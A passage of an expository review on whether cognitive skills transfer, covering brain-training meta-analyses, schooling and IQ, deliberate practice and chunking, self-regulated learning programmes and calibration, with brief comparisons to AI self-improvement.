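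Some defenders of brain training suggest that it helps certain people even if its average effect is zero. They note that people who improve most at the n-back also tend to improve most on reasoning tests. But that correlation can arise without any effect of training, for example if some people were more alert on the day of the second test. And if the average effect really is zero but some people benefit, training must make others worse, which is hard to believe.

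A more favourable review, *Training Willpower* (Audiffren, André and Baumeister, 2022), examined 63 meta-analyses and found small to large gains in self-control and in executive functions, the abilities people use to switch between tasks, update what is in memory and suppress impulses. However, many of these gains were on tests of the abilities people had trained, so they are closer to near transfer than to a rise in general ability.

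The newest meta-analyses have barely changed the argument. *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combined 55 studies with 3,492 healthy participants. It separated updating tasks such as the n-back, in which the contents of memory keep changing, from span tasks, in which people recall a list after a short delay. On outcomes outside working memory, updating training had an effect of 0.12 and span training 0.01. The 0.12 is the same as the older uncorrected average, and it could be a placebo effect because the analysis did not separate active from passive control groups. But expectation should have helped the people who did span training too. The difference could mean that n-back has a small real effect or that the two sets of studies used different kinds of control group, but it could also be chance (p = 0.076).

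Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults*, looked at people with mild cognitive impairment, a condition between normal ageing and dementia. Average far transfer across eight trials was 0.23, but dropped to 0.00 when they removed one trial. At least 12 weeks after training ended, it was 0.02. With so few trials, they could not rule out moderate benefit or harm.

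Individual trials still report wider gains. In *A comparison of single-domain and multidomain executive functions cognitive training*, older adults who trained became better than a control group at remembering to do things, such as taking medicine after breakfast. In *Transfer Effects of Integrated Adaptive Working Memory Training in School-Age Children*, six training sessions helped children with exact arithmetic but gave no specific benefit for estimating. Both papers attribute their results to overlap between the trained abilities and the new task, an explanation close to the one Thorndike and Woodworth proposed in 1901.

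The same pattern appears in sport. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* (Fransen, 2024) reviewed products that promise athletes faster perception and better decisions. These products often improve scores on tests of perception, but there is no consistent evidence that they improve play. In one of the few trials with a realistic measure, nine footballers who trained became better at passing than seven who did not, according to their coaches, but no better at dribbling or shooting.

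### The exception of schooling

Schooling raises intelligence test scores. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 142 estimates from 42 data sets with more than 600,000 participants. People with higher scores tend to stay in education longer, so Ritchie and Tucker-Drob used studies that try to account for this. Some compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, others used changes in the law on how long children must stay in school, and the rest adjusted for scores on an earlier intelligence test.

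Norway, for example, raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, with the change taking effect at different times in different places. Researchers compared the scores of more than 100,000 young men who took an intelligence test at 19 for military service. Each extra year of school added about 3.7 IQ points, according to *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015).

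The gain depends on the stage of education. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* gives the 2018 estimates as 5.2 points for starting school a year earlier, 2.1 for an extra year of basic education and 1.2 for an extra year of higher education. It also casts doubt on the higher education estimate, because the studies behind it relied on adjusting for an earlier test. No test measures ability perfectly, so some of the students' original advantage will remain after the adjustment. The three estimates come from different methods and different people, so their decline doesn't show that the ratio of successive gains (q) is below 1.

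Time may partly explain why school succeeds where brain training fails. The median training programme in Fu and colleagues' meta-analysis lasted 7 hours, while a school year lasts roughly 1,000. Another possible reason is that school teaches many things, some of which appear in intelligence tests, such as the meanings of words.

Ritchie, Bates and Deary tested whether schooling raises general ability or a collection of skills. Psychologists summarise the correlation between people's scores on different mental tests as a single general factor. If schooling raised this factor, scores should rise on every test in proportion to how strongly the test depends on the factor. The study covered 1,091 Scots who took ten different tests at about age 70. Most had also taken an intelligence test at 11. A model in which schooling affected individual tests directly fitted the data better than models in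 which it worked through the general factor.

In the best model, schooling had its strongest link with remembering the details of a story. It had no link with three of the ten tests, which measured working memory by having people repeat digits backwards, put letters and numbers in order, and copy a sequence of positions. So even years of school seem to have had no lasting effect on the ability that n-back training is meant to improve.

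On balance, this evidence favours the view that schooling teaches many separate skills rather than raising general ability, but it is not decisive. More than 50 years had passed since these people left school, so an early effect on general ability could have faded. The researchers also had only one test from childhood, and the models that included an effect on the general factor fitted nearly as well. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that schooling might improve reasoning and memory by teaching better strategies or by demanding more of these abilities while children are growing.

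A taught skill can help with later learning even if general ability stays the same, provided that the later learning uses that skill. Reading, for example, is a specific skill, but a child who can read can learn other subjects from books.

### Capacity and transfer

Brain trainers hoped that practice would enlarge working memory, which many other skills draw on, but it didn't. After 20 sessions, Thompson's participants could manage a 5-back but were not reliably better than anyone else at remembering letters while checking sums. We can therefore learn little from the training studies about what a person with a much larger working memory could do. If differences in working memory cause differences in intelligence, enlarging working memory should raise intelligence, but a training study can test this only if the training enlarges it.

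An AI developer can do this without relying on practice, by building a model with more weights, letting it work with longer inputs, or giving it more computing time for each answer. Human biology fixes the size of working memory, so the failure of n-back training to change it is no reason to expect a similar limit in AI.

Thorndike and Woodworth's explanation for the lack of transfer, by contrast, doesn't depend on brain size. Practice changes whatever the practised task uses, and another task benefits only if it uses some of the same things. If a developer trained a model only on n-back sequences, there would be no obvious reason for it to improve at chemistry, even if the developer doubled its size. Developers give large models broad ability by training them on a huge range of material, which is more like schooling than brain training.

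A larger model may learn more from the same range of material, and may find shared elements that a smaller one misses. But when a model practises on a narrow set of problems, there is still the question, as with a person, of whether the gains transfer to other tasks. Recursive self-improvement requires a model to get better at producing the next improvement, so practice on puzzles will help only to the extent that this work uses the same skills.

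## Deliberate practice and the narrowness of expertise

In May 1978 a student known as SF began practising a memory task simpler than the n-back. A researcher read out random digits, one per second, and SF tried to repeat them in order. The next sequence was one digit longer if he got them all right and one digit shorter if he didn't. He did this for about an hour a day, two to five days a week, for two years. *Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980) describes him as having average memory and intelligence for a college student. His digit span, the longest sequence he could usually repeat, rose from 7 to about 80, four times the highest previously reported in the literature.

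### How SF remembered 80 digits

After every trial SF told the researchers what he had been thinking, so there is an unusually good record of how he improved. For the first four days he repeated the digits to himself, as nearly everyone does, and could recall 8 or 9. On the fourth day he explained that he had reached his limit. On the fifth he passed 10, and mentioned for the first time that he was turning digits into running times.

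SF was a very good long-distance runner. When he heard 3, 4, 9, 2, he thought of 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, which was close to the world record for the mile. After about 60 sessions, he began treating groups of digits that couldn't be times as ages, so 896 became a very old man of 89.6. He also used years, and remembered 1943 as "near the end of World War II". After 100 sessions he could code 95% of the digits he heard.

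SF needed more than his codes to reach 80 digits. *Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) describes a woman who turned digits into dates and times of day, so that 9365342 became 3 September 1965 at 3:42 p.m. She improved about as fast as SF at first, but got stuck at 18 digits, or four coded groups, because she tried to hold all the groups in mind at once. She gave up after about 100 hours. SF decided before each trial how to divide the digits, then stored each coded group at a particular place in that plan. When he began to lose track of the order, he arranged the groups into larger groups, and on day 109 he added another level above those.

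None of this enlarged his short-term memory. His groups were nearly always three or four digits long, and he never combined more than four of them into a larger group. When the researchers made him recite the alphabet for 20 seconds before repeating the digits, he lost only the last few, because the rest were already in long-term memory. By the end he could recall over 90% of the digits from an hour's session, whereas beginners remember almost none.

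Psychologists call this chunking, which means combining several items into one familiar unit, so that remembering the unit brings back the items. A chunk depends on what a person already knows. SF's span for random consonants stayed at about 7 because he couldn't code consonants as running times. His span for digits also depended on how well they fit running times. Early on, when his average was 16, the researchers gave him sequences that didn't fit, and his span fell by about 20%. With sequences made up entirely of possible times, it rose by more than 25%.

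SF's record also allows a rough estimate of the ratio of successive gains (q), which is rarely possible for a person. He went from 7 digits to 16 in about 42 sessions (roughly 0.2 digits per session) and from 16 to about 80 in the next 220 (roughly 0.3), so his gains were not shrinking. But digit span overstates his later gains, because once he had a plan that could hold groups of groups, ten more digits meant only about three more groups to store. A longer digit span also didn't help him invent the next code. He changed his own method several times, which is meta-level work, but there is no sign that he became better at finding methods.

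Other people could learn the method from SF. A second runner, DD, took it up and reached 68 digits after 286 sessions, no faster than SF. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* describes two young adults who learned a similar system, one of whom could repeat 90 digits after only 86 sessions. The researchers had chosen digits to fit the historical dates this person knew, so the comparison with SF isn't fair. Still, teaching can save a learner the time it takes to discover a method, though the learner still has to practice it.

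### What chess masters remember

Chess masters have a similar skill without setting out to acquire it. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed positions to three players, from a master to a novice, for five seconds each and asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. A master can replace nearly every piece on a full board, while a novice manages three or four. But when the pieces were placed at random, players at every level did poorly. The master evidently remembers familiar patterns of pieces, and a random board has few of them.

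In 1996 Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon combined many chess recall experiments and found that experts keep a slight but reliable advantage even when the pieces are placed at random. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo*, the likely reason is that a few small patterns turn up by chance. A small advantage fits the chunking theory better than no advantage would.

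Chase and Ericsson's review covers similar results in other fields. Experienced programmers recalled 18 lines of a short program they had studied, but only 6 when the lines were scrambled. In another experiment, people learned both go and gomoku, which use the same board and stones. They then saw the same position twice, once as a go position and once, rotated and with the colours swapped, as a gomoku position. They recalled nearly twice as many of the stones that mattered in the game they thought they were looking at.

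In that last experiment, the people, the stones and the amount of practice stayed the same, and only the knowledge people applied changed. The result also gives a mechanism for Thorndike and Woodworth's theory that practice transfers only through shared elements. Much of an expert's skill consists of chunks, and a chunk helps with another task only if it appears in that task too.

### The theory of deliberate practice

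If an average student could set a memory record in 250 hours, talent might matter less in other fields than people think. K. Anders Ericsson, one of the researchers who had trained SF, made this argument in 1993 with Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer. They held that people become experts through deliberate practice, which is effortful, repeated work on specific weaknesses, with feedback and usually designed by a teacher. A musician practising this way would repeat the four bars that keep going wrong rather than play through a favourite piece.

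The best-known evidence from Ericsson and his co-authors came from violin students in Germany, who estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in each year of their lives. By the age of 20, the best students had practised for more than 10,000 hours on average, the good ones for about 7,800 and the least accomplished for about 4,600. The writer Malcolm Gladwell turned the best students' average into a "10,000-hour rule", although it described only one group at one age. Ericsson and his co-authors argued that differences in practice could largely explain differences in final performance, without any need to invoke innate talent.

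The violin study could not establish that practice made the students better. Students may practise more because they are doing well, and people do not remember exactly how much they practised at age nine.

Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, combined 88 studies of practice and performance. The correlation between the two was 0.35 on average. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in performance that practice accounts for statistically, which here is 12%. The share depended heavily on the field:

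| Field | Participants | Variation explained | Estimate allowing for measurement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 1,291 | 26% | 41% |
| Music | 1,259 | 21% | 33% |
| Sport | 2,633 | 18% | 28% |
| Education | 5,631 | 4% | 7% |
| Professions | 321 | under 1% | under 1% |

The last column assumes the measures of practice and performance both have a reliability of 0.8, where 1 means no measurement error. The exact percentages need some caution because the researchers published a *Corrigendum* (2018) to the paper, and Progress Focused's *Confirmation of the importance of deliberate practice in the development of excellence* (2020) gives the overall share as 14%.

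These figures describe differences between people, not how much of anyone's skill came from practice. If every pupil at a music school practised for exactly two hours a day, practice would explain none of the variation between them, but they would all be beginners without it. The figures are evidence against the claim that practice accounts for most of the difference between the best performers and everyone else. One study found that chess players had needed anything from about 3,000 to more than 23,000 hours of practice to become masters.

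The results also depended on how practice was measured. Practice explained 20% of the variation in studies where people recalled it in interviews, but only 5% in studies that used diaries or other logs. Logs should be more accurate, which suggests that faulty memory may have inflated the figures from interviews. People who play well might assume they must have practised a lot. But the studies that used logs may also differ in other ways, such as the field they cover.

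*The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* (Macnamara and Maitra, 2019) repeated the violin study. The least accomplished players had again practised the least, about 6,000 hours by the age of 20, but the good and the best players had both practised for about 11,000. Practice explained 26% of the variation in performance, compared with 48% in the original study.

### Whether the practice was deliberate

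Replying to a later meta-analysis of sport, Ericsson objected in *Summing Up Hours of Any Type of Practice Versus Identifying Optimal Practice* (2016) that his critics had counted many kinds of practice that were not deliberate. He restated his definition of deliberate practice as individual practice on tasks chosen by a teacher, with a clear goal and immediate, informative feedback. He also pointed to two estimates that the meta-analysis had left out, in which the amount of individual training with a coach correlated at about 0.9 with athletes' competitive level. His critics answered in *How Important Is Deliberate Practice?* (2016) that his evaluation contained errors and omissions, and that practice still left most of the variation in sports performance unexplained.

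Ericsson's objection is a good one for education and the professions. Most of the education studies compared university students' study time with their grades, and study time can include rereading a textbook, which is not deliberate practice in the way that a violinist's work on a difficult passage is. The figure for professions comes from only 321 people in jobs as different as flying military aircraft and selling insurance.

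It is weaker for music and games. The 1993 study itself measured hours of solitary practice, and when Macnamara and colleagues counted only solitary practice, it explained 23% of the variation in both fields. Macnamara and Maitra also asked their violinists separately about teacher-designed practice. It explained no more of the variation than solitary practice did, and the violinists thought it less relevant to their progress.

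The correlations of 0.9 are hard to interpret. They come from comparing groups of athletes at different levels, and in the 2014 meta-analysis such comparisons produced much higher figures (26%) than objective measures like chess ratings (8%). Athletes who are already good also get more time with coaches. The theory also becomes unfalsifiable if "deliberate practice" comes to mean whatever practice turns out to work. Most likely, good practice is necessary for expertise in these fields, but people gain very different amounts from it.

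### When experience produces skill

The meta-analysis also sorted activities by how predictable they are. Practice explained 24% of the variation in performance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an aircraft emergency. Two psychologists with very different views of experts had already proposed why predictability might matter.

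Daniel Kahneman was known for showing how often professionals misjudge, and Gary Klein for studying how firefighters and nurses make good judgements. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they found to their surprise that they largely agreed. They agreed that experience produces reliable intuition when the environment is regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and people can learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

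Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't say how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already have changed it. Political experts making long-range forecasts do no better than people who read newspapers. They also get very little feedback, since a ten-year forecast takes ten years to check. Forecasters who get regular scores on shorter-term questions have a better chance to learn.

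Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who was often right about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues with his fingers and infected patients because he did not wash his hands in between. These infections seemed to confirm his skill, so more practice would have made him more confident while putting more patients at risk.

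Professionals are often skilled at only part of their job. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and a financial analyst who can predict which firm will sell more products may not know whether its shares are underpriced. Professionals usually can't tell where their skill ends, because a false intuition feels much like a sound one.

SF had nearly ideal feedback because his task was perfectly regular and he knew within minutes whether he had got a sequence right. This helped him choose between methods as well as remember digits. He could try a new code and see by the end of the session whether his span had gone up. A violinist who changes how she practises may need months to find out whether the change helped, and by then she will have changed other things too. A doctor who changes how he learns from his cases may never find out. Feedback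 on a method of learning is usually slower and noisier than feedback on the task itself, so a person trying to improve recursively is likely to run short of feedback on their methods first.

Kahneman and Klein compared professions rather than running experiments, and the professions with good feedback differ from the others in many ways. The figures on predictability are also correlations. Still, in fields where results are late or ambiguous, poor feedback is more likely to be the bottleneck than a lack of practice.

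### Plateaus and the daily limit

Most people stop improving at typing or driving long before old age. Ericsson argued that this happens because a skill becomes automatic once it is good enough, and people stop noticing what they could do better. Deliberate practice is meant to prevent this by always giving the learner something slightly too hard.

Learners who practise attentively can still plateau if their method is limited. The woman stuck at 18 digits was practising hard, with the same feedback as SF, and another 100 hours would probably have done little for her unless she found a way to organise her groups. Another participant did about as well as SF for the first four days, but never found a code and left after a couple of weeks. SF's first plateau ended when he changed his method. His confident report that he had reached his limit turned out to be false in the next session, so even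 a motivated learner's sense of being stuck is poor evidence of a ceiling.

A teacher can often supply the missing method, but once a learner is better than everyone else, there may be nobody who knows what to try next. The previous records for digit span were around 20, so SF and the researchers had no example to follow for most of his two years.

The 1993 paper argued that people can sustain full concentration for only about four hours a day. At that rate, 10,000 hours of practice takes almost seven years, and a 40-year working life allows about 58,000 hours. A better method can make each hour more productive, but it won't add many hours. Tasks can also take longer as they get harder. SF completed about 55 trials an hour at the beginning, but only three when the sequences were longest.

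It is less clear that a lack of practice holds back the best performers. In the replication of the violin study, the good players and the best had practised for equally long, so something else must have separated them. Macnamara and colleagues suggest several possibilities, including starting age, general intelligence and working memory. In one study, pianists with larger working memories were better at sight-reading, even after thousands of hours of practice.

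### Limits of the body and limits of the task

The limits on daily practice, career length and short-term memory capacity come from human biology, as does fatigue. SF never enlarged his short-term memory, but he found a way around its limit for digits, so a biological limit can remain and still stop mattering for a particular task.

Inconsistency is another human limit. In one study that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. A researcher built a simple statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test scores, then used the models to judge new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, because each model weighed the same evidence in the same way every time. In a review of 136 comparisons between human and mechanical judgement, mostly in psychology and medicine,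 the mechanical method was more accurate in 63, the human judges were more accurate in 8, and the rest showed no difference. The mechanical forecasts were still often wrong. People find these tasks hard partly because their judgement is inconsistent and partly because the cues don't predict very much.

The weak cues and delayed results are part of the task, so a machine would face them too, although a machine studying medicine could follow thousands of patients at once while it waited for results.

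The need for field-specific knowledge also comes from the task itself. Researchers estimate that a chess master recognises 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about ten years of serious play to learn. Human biology explains much of why this takes ten years and why each new player has to start again. But a faster learner would still need chess knowledge to play well, and those patterns would be of little use in bridge.

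Self-play in Go nearly removes the human limits on practice, but the resulting expertise is still narrow. AlphaGo Zero played about 4.9 million games in three days, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. The practice made it better only at Go. When its developers wanted a program that could also play chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, much the same learning method worked for all three games, but they trained a separate network from scratch for each, so skill in one game did not carry over to another.

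## Teaching students to manage their own learning

A violinist who does deliberate practice usually has a teacher who picks the exercises, spots the mistakes and decides when to move on. A student who could do these jobs alone might learn any subject better. Education researchers call this self-regulated learning, and schools have tried to teach it for decades. Teaching it has stronger evidence behind it than any other way people have tried to improve metacognition.

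### How students study when left alone

Students left to themselves often choose poor study methods. In a 2009 study by Jeffrey Karpicke, Andrew Butler and Henry Roediger, 177 American university students were asked how they studied; 84% mentioned rereading their notes or textbook and only 11% mentioned testing themselves.

Roediger and Karpicke had compared the two methods in an experiment published in 2006. Students spent four five-minute periods on a short passage about a scientific topic. One group read it in all four. Another read it in three and spent the last writing down everything they could remember. A third group read it only in the first period, then tried to recall it three times without seeing it again. Trying to recall material in order to learn it is called retrieval practice. The students then predicted, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well they would remember the passage in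 a week. Half took a final test five minutes later, and the other half took it after a week.

| Group | Prediction (1 to 7) | Recalled after 5 minutes | Recalled after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four periods of reading | 4.8 | 83% | 40% |
| Three of reading, one of recall | 4.2 | 78% | 56% |
| One of reading, three of recall | 4.0 | 71% | 61% |

The students who only read the passage were the most confident but remembered the least a week later. A passage gets easier to read each time, and students seem to mistake this ease for learning. Trying to recall the passage feels harder but helps them notice what they have forgotten. This error in monitoring then leads to poor control of study, because a student who thinks rereading works has good reason to keep doing it.

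A student who checks her results may still choose the wrong study method. Rereaders remembered more than self-testers five minutes after studying, but this order later reversed. A student who tried both methods and compared her recall at the end of the evening would correctly conclude that rereading had worked better up to then, and would use it to prepare for an exam the following week. The reversal comes from the way people forget, which need not apply to a machine. But any learner that chooses its methods by an early score can make the same mistake if the early score and the final result favor different methods.

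### What the programmes teach

The Education Endowment Foundation's *Metacognition and Self-Regulated Learning* (2025) reviews 297 studies of school programmes. The Foundation is an English charity that pays for trials in schools and summarises research for teachers. Many of the programmes follow a cycle of planning, monitoring and evaluating.

Suppose a class of 12-year-olds is learning to solve word problems in mathematics. In the first lessons, the teacher solves problems at the board while thinking aloud, and sometimes makes a mistake and explains how to notice and correct it. The pupils then learn to plan before starting a problem. They set a goal, restate the question in their own words, say how it resembles problems they have already solved, and choose a method. The teacher may ask them to justify their choice.

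In later lessons, pupils learn to check their understanding as they work, using a short list of questions about what they already know and which steps remain. If a method isn't working, they pick another. When they have finished, they ask whether their answer makes sense and what they could have done differently, and use this review to set a goal for the next lesson. As the teacher gradually withdraws, pupils go from talking through the questions with the teacher to discussing them with a partner, and finally to asking them silently.

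Programmes in other subjects use the same cycle with different strategies. Some writing programmes, for example, teach pupils the acronym POW (pick an idea, organise it, write). Others give pupils a checklist for marking their own drafts.

### The size of the gains

*Components of fostering self-regulated learning among students* (Dignath and Büttner, 2008) combined 49 studies from primary schools and 35 from secondary schools. The average effect size was 0.69, which would put the average trained pupil ahead of about 75% of untrained ones. That figure combines school results with measures of motivation and pupils' use of the strategies.

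*Effectiveness of learning strategy instruction on academic performance* (Donker et al., 2014) covers only performance in school subjects. Across 95 programmes, the average effect was 1.25 in writing, 0.73 in science, 0.66 in mathematics and 0.36 in reading comprehension. University students also gain, though apparently less. *Self-regulated learning training programs enhance university students' academic performance* (Theobald, 2021) reports an average effect of 0.38 across 49 studies with 5,786 participants.

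The gains also last. De Boer, Donker and colleagues (2018), in *Long-Term Effects of Metacognitive Strategy Instruction on Student Academic Performance*, examined 48 programmes that retested pupils after the teaching stopped. The average effect size was 0.50 at the end of the programme and 0.63 at the retest, an average of about five months later.

The Education Endowment Foundation's *Metacognition and self-regulation*, a summary for teachers last reviewed in May 2025, draws on 355 studies. It estimates an average benefit of eight months of extra progress over a year and rates the cost as very low. That benefit is impressive compared with brain training, where the average far transfer disappeared under proper controls, but the estimate is probably too high.

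### Why the estimates shrink

One reason is who writes the test. If a programme teaches pupils to draw a diagram for a certain kind of problem and the researchers then test them on that kind of problem, they are measuring near transfer. A national exam covers far more. Donker and colleagues found an average effect of 0.78 on tests developed by each study's own researchers and 0.45 on independent tests.

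Part of that gap may come from differences between school subjects. About 70% of the reading measures were independent tests, compared with 10% in mathematics, and effects were smaller in reading anyway. Controlling for subject reduced the overall gap to 0.07, which could be due to chance. Within reading, though, effects were still 0.58 higher on the researchers' own tests.

Dignath and Büttner found larger effects when researchers taught the programme than when regular teachers did. Researchers know exactly what the programme requires, and they want it to succeed. The Education Endowment Foundation lowered its rating of the evidence because people connected with the programmes had evaluated many of them, and such evaluations typically report larger effects. An ordinary teacher whose pupils take an independent test should probably expect an effect below the average of 0.45, since that average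 includes programmes taught by researchers.

Programmes also tend to become less effective as they grow. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Thinking, Doing, Talking Science* describes two trials of a programme of that name for pupils aged nine and ten. In the first, with 40 schools, pupils made three months of extra progress in science. For the second, with 205 schools, the developers made the programme easier to deliver widely and cut teachers' training from five days to four. The evaluators found no evidence of a gain.

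### Cognitive Acceleration and its successor

The boldest claims in this field concern Cognitive Acceleration through Science Education (CASE), which Philip Adey and Michael Shayer of King's College London developed in the 1980s. Pupils took 30 one-hour lessons, one every two weeks, during the first two years of secondary school. The lessons taught scientific reasoning, such as how to classify things or design a fair experiment, rather than scientific facts. According to REF's *Cognitive Acceleration*, a case study written for Britain's official assessment of university research, pupils in each lesson get to know the materials, then meet a problem that conflicts with their expectations, build an explanation and finally reflect on how they reached it.

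Adey and Shayer reported in 1993 that the lessons had immediately improved pupils' reasoning but not their science results. The benefit in science appeared three years later, along with benefits in mathematics and English, in their GCSEs, the exams that English pupils take at 16. *Cognitive course boosts exam results*, an article in the teachers' newspaper Tes, gives later figures for about 800 pupils at five schools. Their results were equivalent to raising the share with at least a grade C from 43.7% to 62.5% in science and from 50.3% to 65.9% in English.

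If science lessons at 12 really improved English results at 16, they produced the far transfer that brain trainers had hoped for. That would also suggest that the pupils had become better learners in general, which could explain why the benefit took years to appear.

*Let's Think Secondary Science* (Hanley, Böhnke and colleagues, 2016) points out several weaknesses in this evidence. The 1993 study covered only 24 classes in nine schools, and its analysis ignored two schools that had dropped out or failed to teach the programme. The reasoning tests were based on the same theory of child development as the lessons, so they favoured pupils who had taken the lessons. A later study compared 11 CASE schools with 16 similar schools, but it is unclear how the researchers chose them. Schools that take on a demanding two-year programme may have unusually keen teachers, and *Thought-training 'benefits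 all' pupils* (Tes) reports that critics credited the results to enthusiastic teaching.

Hanley and colleagues then ran a much stronger test of an updated version of the programme, Let's Think Secondary Science, which the developers had cut from 30 lessons to 19. They randomly assigned 53 schools with more than 8,000 pupils either to teach it for two years or to continue their normal science lessons. In the seventh lesson, pupils discuss how to group the animals around a pond, then sort cards of birds by size and discover that size has no natural dividing lines. They regroup the birds by a more useful feature and check whether a hummingbird fits their system. For homework, they design a classification for something outside science.

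At the end of the two years, pupils in the programme averaged 46.3 out of 90 on a science test and the others averaged 46.4. The effect size was about −0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.04, so even a small average benefit at that point is unlikely. The study also found no sign of transfer to English or mathematics. The programme group scored lower in both (−0.15 and −0.11), but only some schools took each test and the analysis could detect only gains, so these figures are weak evidence of harm.

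This result doesn't settle whether CASE worked. The original programme had shown no benefit in science at the same stage, and the trial ended three years before the pupils took their GCSEs. Hanley and colleagues had planned to measure reasoning too, but could not find a suitable test independent of the programme. Pupils also gave up some ordinary science lessons for the programme without doing measurably worse in science, which is mildly in its favour.

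Delivery was also patchy. A quarter of the teachers who answered a survey had taught six or fewer of the 19 lessons, although some shared a class with a colleague. Most teachers followed the lesson plans well, but many ran out of time. Only two of the eight lessons that evaluators watched clearly included the final part, in which pupils reflect on their thinking and connect it to other situations. This is the metacognitive part and the most likely to produce transfer. The trial is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to fit metacognition into an ordinary 50-minute lesson than of how it affects pupils who practise it.

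The evidence for delayed far transfer still comes from the weaker studies, and a stronger study that looked for immediate transfer found none. Relying on the CASE results would be unwise until a randomised trial that follows pupils to 16 replicates them.

### A general skill or a set of strategies

Students who do better after these programmes might have acquired a general ability to manage their learning, or several strategies that each work for certain kinds of material. Donker and colleagues found that the most effective strategies differed between subjects. *Enhancing teachers' instruction on how to study* (2024), which combined earlier reviews, likewise found that the effect of a strategy depends on what the subject requires students to learn. Reciting dates from memory helps with a history quiz, but not much with planning an essay about the causes of a war.

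Donker and colleagues found that teaching pupils about strategies themselves, such as when and why to use them, helped in every subject they examined. This looks more like a general skill, but de Boer and colleagues cite a 1996 meta-analysis which found that students struggled to transfer learning skills to new tasks. They recommend teaching strategies again for each new kind of task. The Education Endowment Foundation also advises schools to teach strategies within normal subjects rather than in separate lessons on thinking skills.

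Most programmes teach metacognition through a particular topic, as did 256 of the 297 studies in the Education Endowment Foundation's 2025 review, though the review did not establish that this was necessary. Teaching this way also makes the results harder to interpret. If a programme teaches through mathematics and tests mathematics, scores will rise whether pupils have learned to manage their learning in general or only to manage mathematics problems. Telling the two apart requires a test in a different subject. The CASE studies and the trial of CASE's successor included such tests, but their results disagree.

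Better self-management may not produce all of the gain. In *Self-regulated learning partially mediates the effect of self-regulated learning interventions on achievement*, Jansen, van Leeuwen and colleagues examined programmes in higher education and found that improvements in how students regulated their learning explained only part of the improvement in their results. The rest might come from students spending more time on the material, or from changes in their studying that the questionnaires missed.

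On this evidence, the programmes mostly teach subject-specific strategies and, to a lesser extent, a general habit of planning and checking. The habit is of little use without subject knowledge. A pupil who asks whether her answer makes sense can reject a door height of 20 metres because she knows roughly how tall doors are. If she has just started chemistry and calculates that a reaction releases 20 kilojoules, she can ask the same question but won't know whether the figure is plausible.

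### Whether better learners get better at improving

Lasting gains of this size could be the first round of a compounding process. To find out, researchers would have to compare how much further trained and untrained students can improve their learning methods in the same amount of time.

The meta-analyses do not make this comparison. They measure results in school subjects, and sometimes motivation or strategy use. The Education Endowment Foundation lists ten other kinds of outcome reported in the studies it reviewed, including students' awareness of their own thinking and how accurately they judge what they have learned, but none is the ability to improve a strategy or invent a new one.

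The closest evidence comes from de Boer and colleagues, who found that trained pupils moved further ahead of untrained ones after programmes had ended. Measured directly, the additional gain was 0.12 standard deviations, and the researchers suggest that the pupils' learning skills had continued to develop. If we treat the programme as one round and the months after it as the next, the ratio of successive gains (q) is about 0.12/0.50, or 0.24. The second round had no teaching, however, so this isn't a fair measure of what a second programme would add.

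The growth was also statistically significant only after De Boer and colleagues reduced the influence of three programmes whose effects fell sharply after they ended. With the original figures, it was not significant (p = 0.056).

Even if the growth is real, it need not come from better methods. A pupil who learns a little faster than her classmates will pull further ahead every month while studying in the same way. Whether or not her methods are still improving, her lead should grow over time. The time between the two tests ranged from 3 to 108 weeks, yet de Boer and colleagues found no relation between its length and the amount of growth. This fits a small one-off gain better than a steadily growing lead. The gain may have come from pupils needing a few weeks to get used to the strategies. But the programmes differed in so many other ways that a real trend could have gone unnoticed.

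De Boer and colleagues report that earlier meta-analyses found longer programmes no more effective than shorter ones. If each week of training made the next week more productive, the longer programmes should have been much more effective. They may have been less intensive, but most of the benefit seems to come early.

The design of the programmes may be part of the reason. Adults choose the strategies, write the checklists and decide what counts as good work, so pupils get better at following these procedures but don't change them. Some AI agents, by contrast, have added performance tracking and memory to themselves. A programme meant to produce compounding gains would have to teach pupils to test their own methods, for example by studying half of a word list one way and half another, then comparing their recall a week later. Each comparison takes a week and a few dozen words, and the result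 may not hold for the next subject.

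## Training people to judge their own accuracy

A learner who can't tell whether a change helped will keep bad changes along with good ones. People mostly rely on their own sense of how well they are doing. That sense can be badly wrong, as it was for the students who felt most confident about a passage they had only reread. If training could make it more accurate, people could choose better methods in any subject without waiting for an exam.

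### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 days, it will rain on about 70 of them. Forecasters commonly measure their accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

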